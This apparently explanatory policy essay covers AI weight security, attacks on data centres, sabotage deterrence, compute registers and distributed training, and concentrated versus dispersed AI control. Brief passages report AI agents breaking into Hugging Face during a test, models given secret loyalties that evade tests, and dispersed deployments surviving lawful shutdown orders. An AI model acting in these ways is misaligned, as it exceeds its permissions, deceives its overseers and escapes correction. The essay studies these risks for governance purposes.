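Some sites are less secure than others. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that thieves can still get the weights from a less secure copy, even if security is otherwise comprehensive. Suppose an operator has three sites, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk of theft, and lends a copy to a customer whose site has a 20 per cent risk. The yearly chance of at least one theft rises from about 3 to 22 per cent, and further spending on the operator's own sites could not bring it below 20 per cent.

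The poorly protected copy may even be the developer's own. In the talk *Security*, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a security standard for AI developers, said that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

To keep the total yearly risk at 1 per cent with 50 sites, the operator would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.02 per cent, which is about a fiftieth of the risk allowed if there were only one site.

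Shared weaknesses affect theft and outages in opposite ways. If the only way to steal the weights is through a flaw common to all 50 sites, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone finds it in a year, the total risk is 1 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent if each site had an independent 1 per cent risk. In practice, sites also face local risks, such as a bribed technician, so the true figure for 50 sites would lie between these two or higher.

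None of this matters for an open-weight model, whose operator can put copies wherever they are useful.

### Protecting weights against a state

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, multifactor login |
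| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All copies on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, who can use the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

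The number of copies of the weights matters from SL2 onwards, because RAND treats keeping them on a few controlled systems as a prerequisite for many other protections. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

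The levels are still in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts them to know-how, such as training methods, which is harder to contain because it is spread across documents, code and people's heads. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what that would involve. It is still a preliminary draft, and was written for the SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard is meant to stop an operation comparable to one run by 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

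Under the draft, machines that handle the weights of the most sensitive models sit in a "weight enclave" inside a larger air-gapped network. The racks have shielding against radio signals that could leak data, and doors admit one person at a time. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter protected areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs. The network may connect several buildings through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but each enclave must be inside a single facility. Large transfers between enclaves must go by courier on encrypted disks.

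Much of the cost of such protection is per site, so fewer sites cost less to protect. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people. A site with ten posts needs 50 guards, whether it has 100,000 accelerators or 72, and 50 such sites need 2,500. A rack in a vehicle can't have ten guard posts, a shielded room and a separate entrance for each person.

Limiting how fast data can leave a site could work better at small sites. If a site's connection allowed only the 670 GB a day that DeepSeek's whole service produced in February 2025, a thief using all of that bandwidth could copy the 1,050 GB of Mistral Large 4 in about a day and a half. A site with a fiftieth of the users would need a fiftieth of the bandwidth, so copying the model would take 78 days. But a thief who had broken into all 50 sites could copy a different piece of the weights from each and still finish in about a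 day and a half. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered very useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work.

Even the draft SL5 standard doesn't cover an ordinary public service. It is mainly for developers that use their best models internally to automate AI research, on systems with no connection to outside networks. RAND said that protecting a model at SL5 while customers use it would require new equipment. Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial protections on Nvidia's current Blackwell chips aren't designed to stop someone with physical access to the hardware, such as the owner of a sealed installation.

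### The drone strikes on AWS

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain by exploding nearby. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings.

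The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. According to an internal AWS document described in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, 14 racks were out of service and five more were affected at one of the Dubai sites, where the cooling also failed. Customers lost services including banking, payments, food delivery and ride-hailing. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected it.

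AWS customers can protect themselves against the loss of one zone by using several. The strikes took out two of the UAE's three zones at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says this broke standard recovery plans. If two zones each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, both would fail on the same day about once in 27 years. That calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit both zones.

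Some customers moved to another region quickly. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, did so overnight and reported full service the next day. In Bahrain, AWS advised customers to leave after the first zone was damaged in March, and most had left by the time a second zone failed a few weeks later, in April, and took the whole region offline, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB to its customers, says that those still in Bahrain could neither move their work out nor restore it from a backup held only there.

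In late April, Amazon said it expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September it announced that data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones, could not be recovered. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes both notices. By late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE were still down, and Amazon had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

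An operator running a language model would have recovered more easily than many of these customers. The weights are the same everywhere, so a copy in another region can fully replace the lost one once enough accelerators are free to run it. But a company that keeps stored conversations and safety logs only at the site where the model runs could lose them along with the site.

Dispersal helps against such attacks if there are many more sites than the enemy can hit. An enemy able to knock out ten sites could shut down a service that has three, but a service with 50 equal sites would keep four-fifths of its capacity. A handful of large sites may not be enough. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, and disrupted email, payments and navigation. The buildings also housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips that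 Russia will find hard to replace, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

The alternative to dispersal is to strengthen the buildings. Brookings lists reinforced construction, jamming and air defences, but warns that they are expensive and may not stop an attack on the power supply or a sustained attack by cheap drones. The UAE is considering both approaches. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports interest in underground sites, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) says the country may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus over many locations.

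Spreading the campus out would protect it against drones but make it harder to guard against theft. An operator could partly avoid this trade-off by keeping its best model at two or three heavily guarded sites and putting an older or smaller one everywhere else. After an attack on the main sites, users would still have a weaker model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want AI sites to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, before it succeeded. The rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or endanger everyone by losing control of it. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to build one. The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction",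 or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threatened attacks begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or quietly spoiling a training run. They escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then to missiles, and finally to attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary, but they would still like large data centres to be far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

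All of this requires a state to know where its rival's project is and to be able to damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a similar arrangement is stable only if each side has enough visibility and capacity for sabotage. A state could weaken its rival's visibility and capacity for sabotage by burying or scattering its own computers.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also expect that cooling it would be difficult and that adding many more chips later would be prohibitively hard. They warn that rivals could sabotage it during construction. Even after it opened, hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could threaten other targets instead.

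Hendrycks and colleagues' answer applies better to one enormous underground site than to 50 ordinary ones, which a state could build quickly and expand one at a time. Some of it still applies to the 50 sites, because spreading a project out doesn't make its staff more loyal, and a flaw in shared software could disable every site at once, as the AWS outage suggests. But a rival that had to use missiles would need to attack many places, which is near the severe end of their list of options. Spreading out the sites therefore leaves room for deterrence but removes some of the milder options.

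*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the arrangement would rest entirely on threats to fire ballistic missiles, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. A government might not believe that its rival would risk a war over a data centre, and might find out too late that it would.

How soon this becomes a problem depends partly on whether developers can train the strongest models at scattered sites. The draft SL5 standard suggests that doing so would mean giving up some protection against theft. It confines each enclave to one building and has large transfers go by courier. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across several sites may therefore be infeasible, or may need very different methods, such as combining the results of reinforcement learning once a day. A state that feared both theft and missile attack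 would have to decide which threat mattered more.

A trained model is easy to scatter, since copying a terabyte or so of weights to another site takes hours. Sabotage meant to keep a model out of a rival's hands therefore has to happen before training ends. Some of the development that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most could also be scattered. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, working around the clock to design its successor. If that AI were no larger than DeepSeek's 2025 model, two racks might run all 10,000 copies, judging by how many conversations DeepSeek's service handled per chip. But the copies' experiments would need far more computing, and training a successor from scratch would probably still need a large site.

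The strikes in the Gulf show that a state can find large data centres, hit them with drones and put them out of action for months. There is less evidence that attacks and threats deter AI development. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and funds that supported AI companies aiding attacks on the country. Yet work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued without any broad stoppage, according to EnterpriseAM, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. This is an imperfect test of deterrence, because the projects are mostly commercial and Iran hadn't tied its threats to a particular kind of AI development.

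### Surviving a lawful order

A deployment that can survive an enemy's attack can also survive a legitimate order to stop from a court, a regulator or its own developer. The chance of stopping every copy of a model falls as the number of copies grows. Mobile units that an army has set to keep running through enemy jamming will also keep running when headquarters can't get through to withdraw a faulty model.

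Legitimate authorities do have advantages over an enemy. The operator can give them a list of sites, and it can program each installation to obey a signed stop command that nobody can forge. These advantages disappear if the operator refuses to cooperate or has lost track of the copies.

The effect of an order also depends on whether it applies to a building or to the company that runs the model. Careem left a damaged region in one night, and a company could leave a country just as fast if a court there closed its data centre. Spreading sites over several countries weakens each host state's control over the company, whether the state is abusing its power or enforcing a reasonable law. The order Anthropic received in June applied to the company itself, so moving the two models to another data centre would not have avoided it.

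## Can authorities find the computers that run and train AI?

Authorities can find the sites where developers train frontier models, because tens of thousands of accelerators use as much power as a town and buying them leaves records. A machine that only runs a finished model can fit in one rack or on a desk, so a register of every data centre could still miss most such machines.

### What gives a large site away

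An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why a site of that size is hard to hide. Satellite images can show its substations and transmission lines, and thermal images show its waste heat. Builders, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers also know about it.

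Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Epoch AI's public list covers nearly half of the world's AI computing, which gives some idea of how much can be found without secret sources or legal powers.

High power use doesn't prove that a building contains AI hardware. Ansari notes that climate simulations and other scientific computing can look much the same on a meter, and that no published study has measured how often power data would cause a false alarm. Data from inside a site is more informative. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it on operators who try to mislead it.

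Authorities can also track AI chips from the factory. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. An inspector could start counting chips at a handful of factories, although China is building its own supply chain.

### Thresholds in law

Ansari gives three reasons why governments regulate computing and not data or algorithms: they can detect it, deny people access to it, and measure it. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which for a language model is roughly:

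*training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute. A dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26. It requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

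These thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check them. For companies that operate openly, this weakness is less serious than it sounds, because crossing either threshold in a reasonable time takes a large site. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in 12 days and California's in four months, while 16 H100s would take 20 years and 200 years respectively.

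A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. The computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if a threshold matches the largest run when it is set, the largest run three years later would exceed it by a factor of about 64. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26.

### A treaty to register every cluster

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, far less than today's frontier models use. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

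To enforce these limits, states would register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

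Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. But the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a monitored data centre and use it over a network. In effect, the treaty would make computing more centralised so that inspectors could watch it.

The table assumes that all the chips are in one place and run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Planned registration |
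|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The last column conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to register everything. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters, since they draw 11 kilowatts, about what a home charger for an electric car can draw. Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, and a lower one harder still. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

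### How training spreads across sites

A register of large sites is most useful if each training run has to happen at one of them. Large developers already train across several, usually with a method called data parallelism:

1. Each site receives a complete copy of the weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site works through some of its data and calculates how the weights should change.
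3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every site applies the average, so that all the copies match again, and moves on to more data.

In the standard version, the sites exchange changes after every step. With *DiLoCo*, a method from 2023, they exchange them much less often. *INTELLECT-1 Release* explains that each cluster takes 100 to 500 steps alone before sharing the result. The clusters can therefore use slower connections, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work.

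A company with enough money can avoid that waste. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable would connect the sites. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

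Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that the sites update 1.8 million times, or once every five seconds or so. For each update, the exchange would take:

*exchange time = size of the changes ÷ connection speed + travel time*

The changes come to about 1,150 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. A connection of 6,000 terabits a second would carry them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.02 seconds to travel round the network. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

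Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power, because it is simpler to build and run.

Such a run would be easy to find. Its smallest site would have over four times the power of 100,000 H100s. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough computing for a frontier run, however many sites they use. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases and see the fibre being laid. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing from them, and could compare records to identify customers who rent from several.

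This reply is weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, developers may need neither very large sites nor new fibre. Erdil told Transformer that researchers don't yet understand this kind of training as well as other kinds.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Some start-ups and volunteers train models over ordinary internet connections. *Agora* (2026) describes how contributors trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model that anyone could help train. On standard tests, it was competitive with models of similar size trained in conventional data centres, though the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Rahman compares it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

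The table compares these runs with Grok 4. For INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, the number of operations comes from the formula above.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | How many times larger Grok 4's training was |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |

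Even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the computing needed to reach the EU's threshold. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025, and promises to train it again in public and publish the weights. Estimating how much computing the model used requires the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters.

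Internet training is growing about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* Frontier training has been growing about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fivefold each year, and a thousandfold gap would take more than four years to close. The gap was probably wider than that when Covenant-72B appeared, since Grok 4 dates from 2025. Epoch AI considers internet training technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that its organisers will gather enough computing this decade.

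Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is much more optimistic. It describes independent contributors as "training frontier-scale models" and argues that they have answered every major objection. The projects do show that strangers can train a working model together, but the article is wrong about their scale, since Covenant-72B fell a thousand times short of Grok 4.

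### One coordinator or many contributors

Epoch AI's 23 sites would have one owner, whereas Pluralis-8B had hundreds of contributors. Kryś and colleagues argue that this difference matters more to governments than the number of sites.

If one company coordinates a training run, an authority needs to find only that company. The authority can demand a list of the sites, and one order can stop the work at all of them. OpenAI paused its own training runs in August and September 2026 without having to persuade anyone else.

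A project with many independent contributors is easy to discover because it has to recruit them, but stopping it is harder. Some projects aim for full decentralisation, in which the machines coordinate directly with one another. If some machines drop out, the others carry on, and new ones get the weights and instructions from those already taking part. No single person or company could stop the run, so an authority would have to reach contributors in many countries.

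Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised. According to *Agora*, no single entity owned or directed the machines that trained Pluralis-8B, but the organisers ran a few of them. An authority might therefore be able to disrupt such a project by approaching its organisers or acting against the website where people join. But closing the project won't remove the model once contributors have the finished weights.

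### Why models in use are harder to count

Running a model takes much less coordination than training one, because copies that serve different users don't need to communicate. Authorities may therefore have no traffic between sites to detect, and an air-gapped copy sends nothing to outside networks.

A copy can also run on little hardware. Mistral Large 4 needs only fourteen H100s, just below the draft treaty's limit of 16. A shipping container with four racks would be well above the limit, but a server with four B200s in a vehicle would be below it, as would any laptop or phone.

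The number of chips at a large site isn't enough to work out how many copies of a model it holds. A registered site with 100,000 H100s could hold about 7,000 copies of Mistral Large 4, or none if its chips were being used for something else. Inspectors would need information from inside the site to find out.

AI inspectors could have far more places to check than nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, while SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 machines offering language models on the internet alone. Most of those machines were probably of little interest to an inspector, who would still need a way to tell which ones mattered.

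Legal thresholds offer little help with this, because they count the operations used to train a model, not the copies people run afterwards. The draft treaty also concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues say controls on inference would require more invasive measures, so they want to prevent dangerous models from being trained. They accept that nobody can stop people using models whose weights are already public, and would ban only further training of them above 10^23 operations.

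*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would oversee the running of AI as well as its training. Verification hardware would report to the agency and the chips' custodian how much computing the chips performed. These reports could reveal unexpectedly heavy use, but not whether it came from one large model or many small ones. An air-gapped machine would have to store its reports for an inspector to collect.

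The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, since the model has to attempt each task before its weights change. An inspector who sees only how the chips behave may find it harder to tell the two apart.

### Finding what thresholds miss

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models AI training spread across many small sites and finds that thresholds alone can fail. His recommended remedies mostly involve tracking chips and people.

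A chip registry would record who owns each chip and every transfer until the chip is destroyed. Training across scattered sites wastes some computing, so it needs more chips than training at one site, and authorities would have a better chance of noticing it if the registry covered most chips. Chips that can prove their location would make the registry easier to check, but many older chips can't.

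The registry would also have to cover chips bought before it began. Authorities could reconstruct many of those purchases from the sales records of chip designers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server makers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues think even secret government projects will probably have bought chips through traceable suppliers at some point. The records would still have gaps, since by their estimate smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The researchers suggest paying people to hand in chips, including broken ones that somebody might otherwise repair.

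Financial records provide a separate check. Rahman compares unusual chip orders to bank transactions that people split up to avoid reporting rules, which investigators already know how to detect. Checking financial records should work well for private companies in market economies, where an order worth millions of dollars involves banks, suppliers and accountants. It would be less effective against a government that controls all of them.

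Whistleblowing becomes more likely as an operation grows, because more sites need more staff. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the operation, the chance of at least one report is 18 per cent with 20 employees and over 99 per cent with 500. Rewards can make each person more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

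Rahman rates whistleblowers as having low effectiveness against a state, because a programme in one country can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. Scher and colleagues consider them very useful for international checks, since they can reveal things that foreign inspectors can't see. Both views seem reasonable. If fear of punishment reduced each employee's chance of reporting to 0.01 per cent, a project with 500 employees would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing a report, but that one report could be more useful than years of satellite images.

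Inspectors can then visit a suspected site at short notice. Both proposals cite precedents from arms control, including the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear forces, up to 18 a year. At that rate, visiting 1,000 suspected computing sites would take over 55 years, so inspectors would need purchase records or a tip to choose which ones to visit. If a visit succeeds, the staff and records there may identify the other sites.

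The draft treaty would also limit the number of sites inspectors have to visit. States could not spread their chips over so many sites that monitoring became infeasible, and would have to merge sites on request. Inspectors might also have to be able to reach every registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A deployable unit that moves with an army would have trouble meeting these conditions.

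### Can governments control computing at all?

Some sceptics think that any limit on computing will fail because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. An estimate by Scher and colleagues supports this view. They calculate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to need registering, could do that training in three days, and the run would be too small to need permission.

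They propose restricting research into better training methods as well. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep them narrow, but they see no other way to stop ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They therefore concede much of the sceptics' case, because in their view limits on chips alone would work only for a time.

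Kryś and colleagues defend computing controls on the narrower ground that better training methods also help the companies with the most chips, which can quickly adopt anything that works for smaller groups. The strongest models will therefore probably still come from large sites, and measures such as export controls will still affect who can build them. Ansari notes that tracking chips is practical because so few companies make them, but cautions that this may change before the more ambitious tracking hardware is ready.

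Authorities can find the computers that train frontier AI more easily than those that run it. They may always be able to find the few sites that train the strongest models, but those models' abilities soon spread to smaller machines. In 2026, models that run on laptops began to match the leading models of mid-2025 on general tests. If that pace continues and developers keep publishing weights, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a frontier model may have only about a year before models with similar abilities can run on too many machines to count.

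## Should few or many parties hold control?

If only a few parties control powerful AI, fewer can cause a disaster through carelessness, but each has more power to abuse. Which danger is greater depends largely on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Some proposals avoid the choice between few and many parties by keeping the machines in one place and dividing authority over them.

### The case for few

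The argument for few holders is that one developer's mistake could cause a catastrophe, however careful the others are. A developer might lose control of a sufficiently capable model, or release one that helps people make a biological weapon. Each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one is careless.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would gather most AI chips into monitored facilities, rests on this reasoning. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international institution develop advanced AI and that its member states ban such work everywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.) Others could still build narrow models, and the members would share the benefits of the advanced ones.

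A single project would have no competitor to race against. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" and calls on companies to slow down, but he wants them to coordinate rather than merge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI and argues that the risk depends on the safeguards each adopts. He would still try to keep that number down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

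These proposals assume that governments can keep everyone else out and that the remaining developers will be careful. A project with no competitors has one less reason to cut corners, but it also has no rival that could produce a safer model and show what the project is doing wrong.

### The case for many

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against restricting AI to a few holders. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They doubt that such policies can last, because the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread, states can easily afford to train it, and the cost of training keeps falling.

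In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This understates the importance of chips. But limiting chips delays the spread of an ability more than it prevents it, because models that run on small machines catch up within a year or so.

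Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction makes failures worse. If many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If society has relied on keeping a model secret, it will be unprepared when someone steals the weights. When only a few companies have the most capable models, only their researchers can study those models closely enough to make them safer. Advocates of open weights often make the same point.

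Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. In cybersecurity, this includes paying people who report software flaws and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their own systems. In biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping track of dangerous materials. Most of these measures would help under any system of control, and a government could adopt them while also restricting AI.

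The disagreement is about measures such as publishing weights and having several regulators compete. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, though weights already published could not be recalled.

### Whether defenders can keep up

The case for resilience is fairly strong in cybersecurity. Software companies have long used automated tools that find flaws faster than any person could, and these tools are also free to attackers. Defenders benefit more because they have full access to their own systems and can run the tools before releasing a product. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early years of the internet were much worse, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect another difficult transition with AI, especially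 for power grids, hospitals and small public agencies. They accept that restricting access may help for a short time.

Their argument about biological weapons is less convincing. They point out that information about such weapons is already online, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But a capable model could also help someone work out why an experiment failed, which a web page can't do. Defence is also slower than it is for software. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture.

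Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the risk is zero. They expect organisations to try AI in minor roles first and to reject a system that misbehaves. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to trust them with an important job. The attack was far from catastrophic, but it shows that cautious adoption by customers doesn't protect against accidents inside a developer.

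Resilience also requires competent government. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of organisations have to act on the agencies' warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for this kind of competence, and suggest that restrictions are tempting partly because the executive can impose them alone. A restriction that delays the spread of a dangerous ability by six months does little good unless defenders use that time to prepare.

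Someone can accept their policies without accepting their view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that their conclusions may be right because AI is *not* normal, and that this makes it more urgent to avoid slowing defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks. It also argues that the West should keep control of the technology, so it doesn't support giving AI to everyone.

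### Who watches the controller?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could misuse a monopoly on frontier AI. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people. Davidson et al. think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

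They describe three ways in which AI would increase the risk. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that tests don't detect, so that it appears to serve the public until it can help whoever it is loyal to. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as planning cyberattacks or designing weapons. Only one company, or a few people at the top of it, might have this access.

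Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that one disloyal model can't control all of them. None of this requires publishing weights. A developer could give a legislature or an auditor access to the same model the executive uses, running on the same machines, so they can analyse the executive's plans with equal skill.

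The argument weighs heavily against a single international project, which would hold the kind of exclusive abilities that Davidson and colleagues fear. The argument depends on the assumptions that AI will surpass leading experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and that the plotters can control their own systems. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* doubts the second assumption, because people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and can't easily have other people supervise it, which might make it easy for a disloyal AI to seize power for itself.

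A simple model combines the dangers of accident and abuse. Suppose *n* parties each control a powerful AI system. Over a decade, each has a chance *f* of causing a catastrophic accident that nobody contains, and a chance *m* of trying to seize power. Suppose also that a seizure succeeds only if every holder takes part. If all these events are independent:

*chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − f)^n × (1 − m^n)*

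The table assumes a 5 per cent chance that any one holder tries to seize power.

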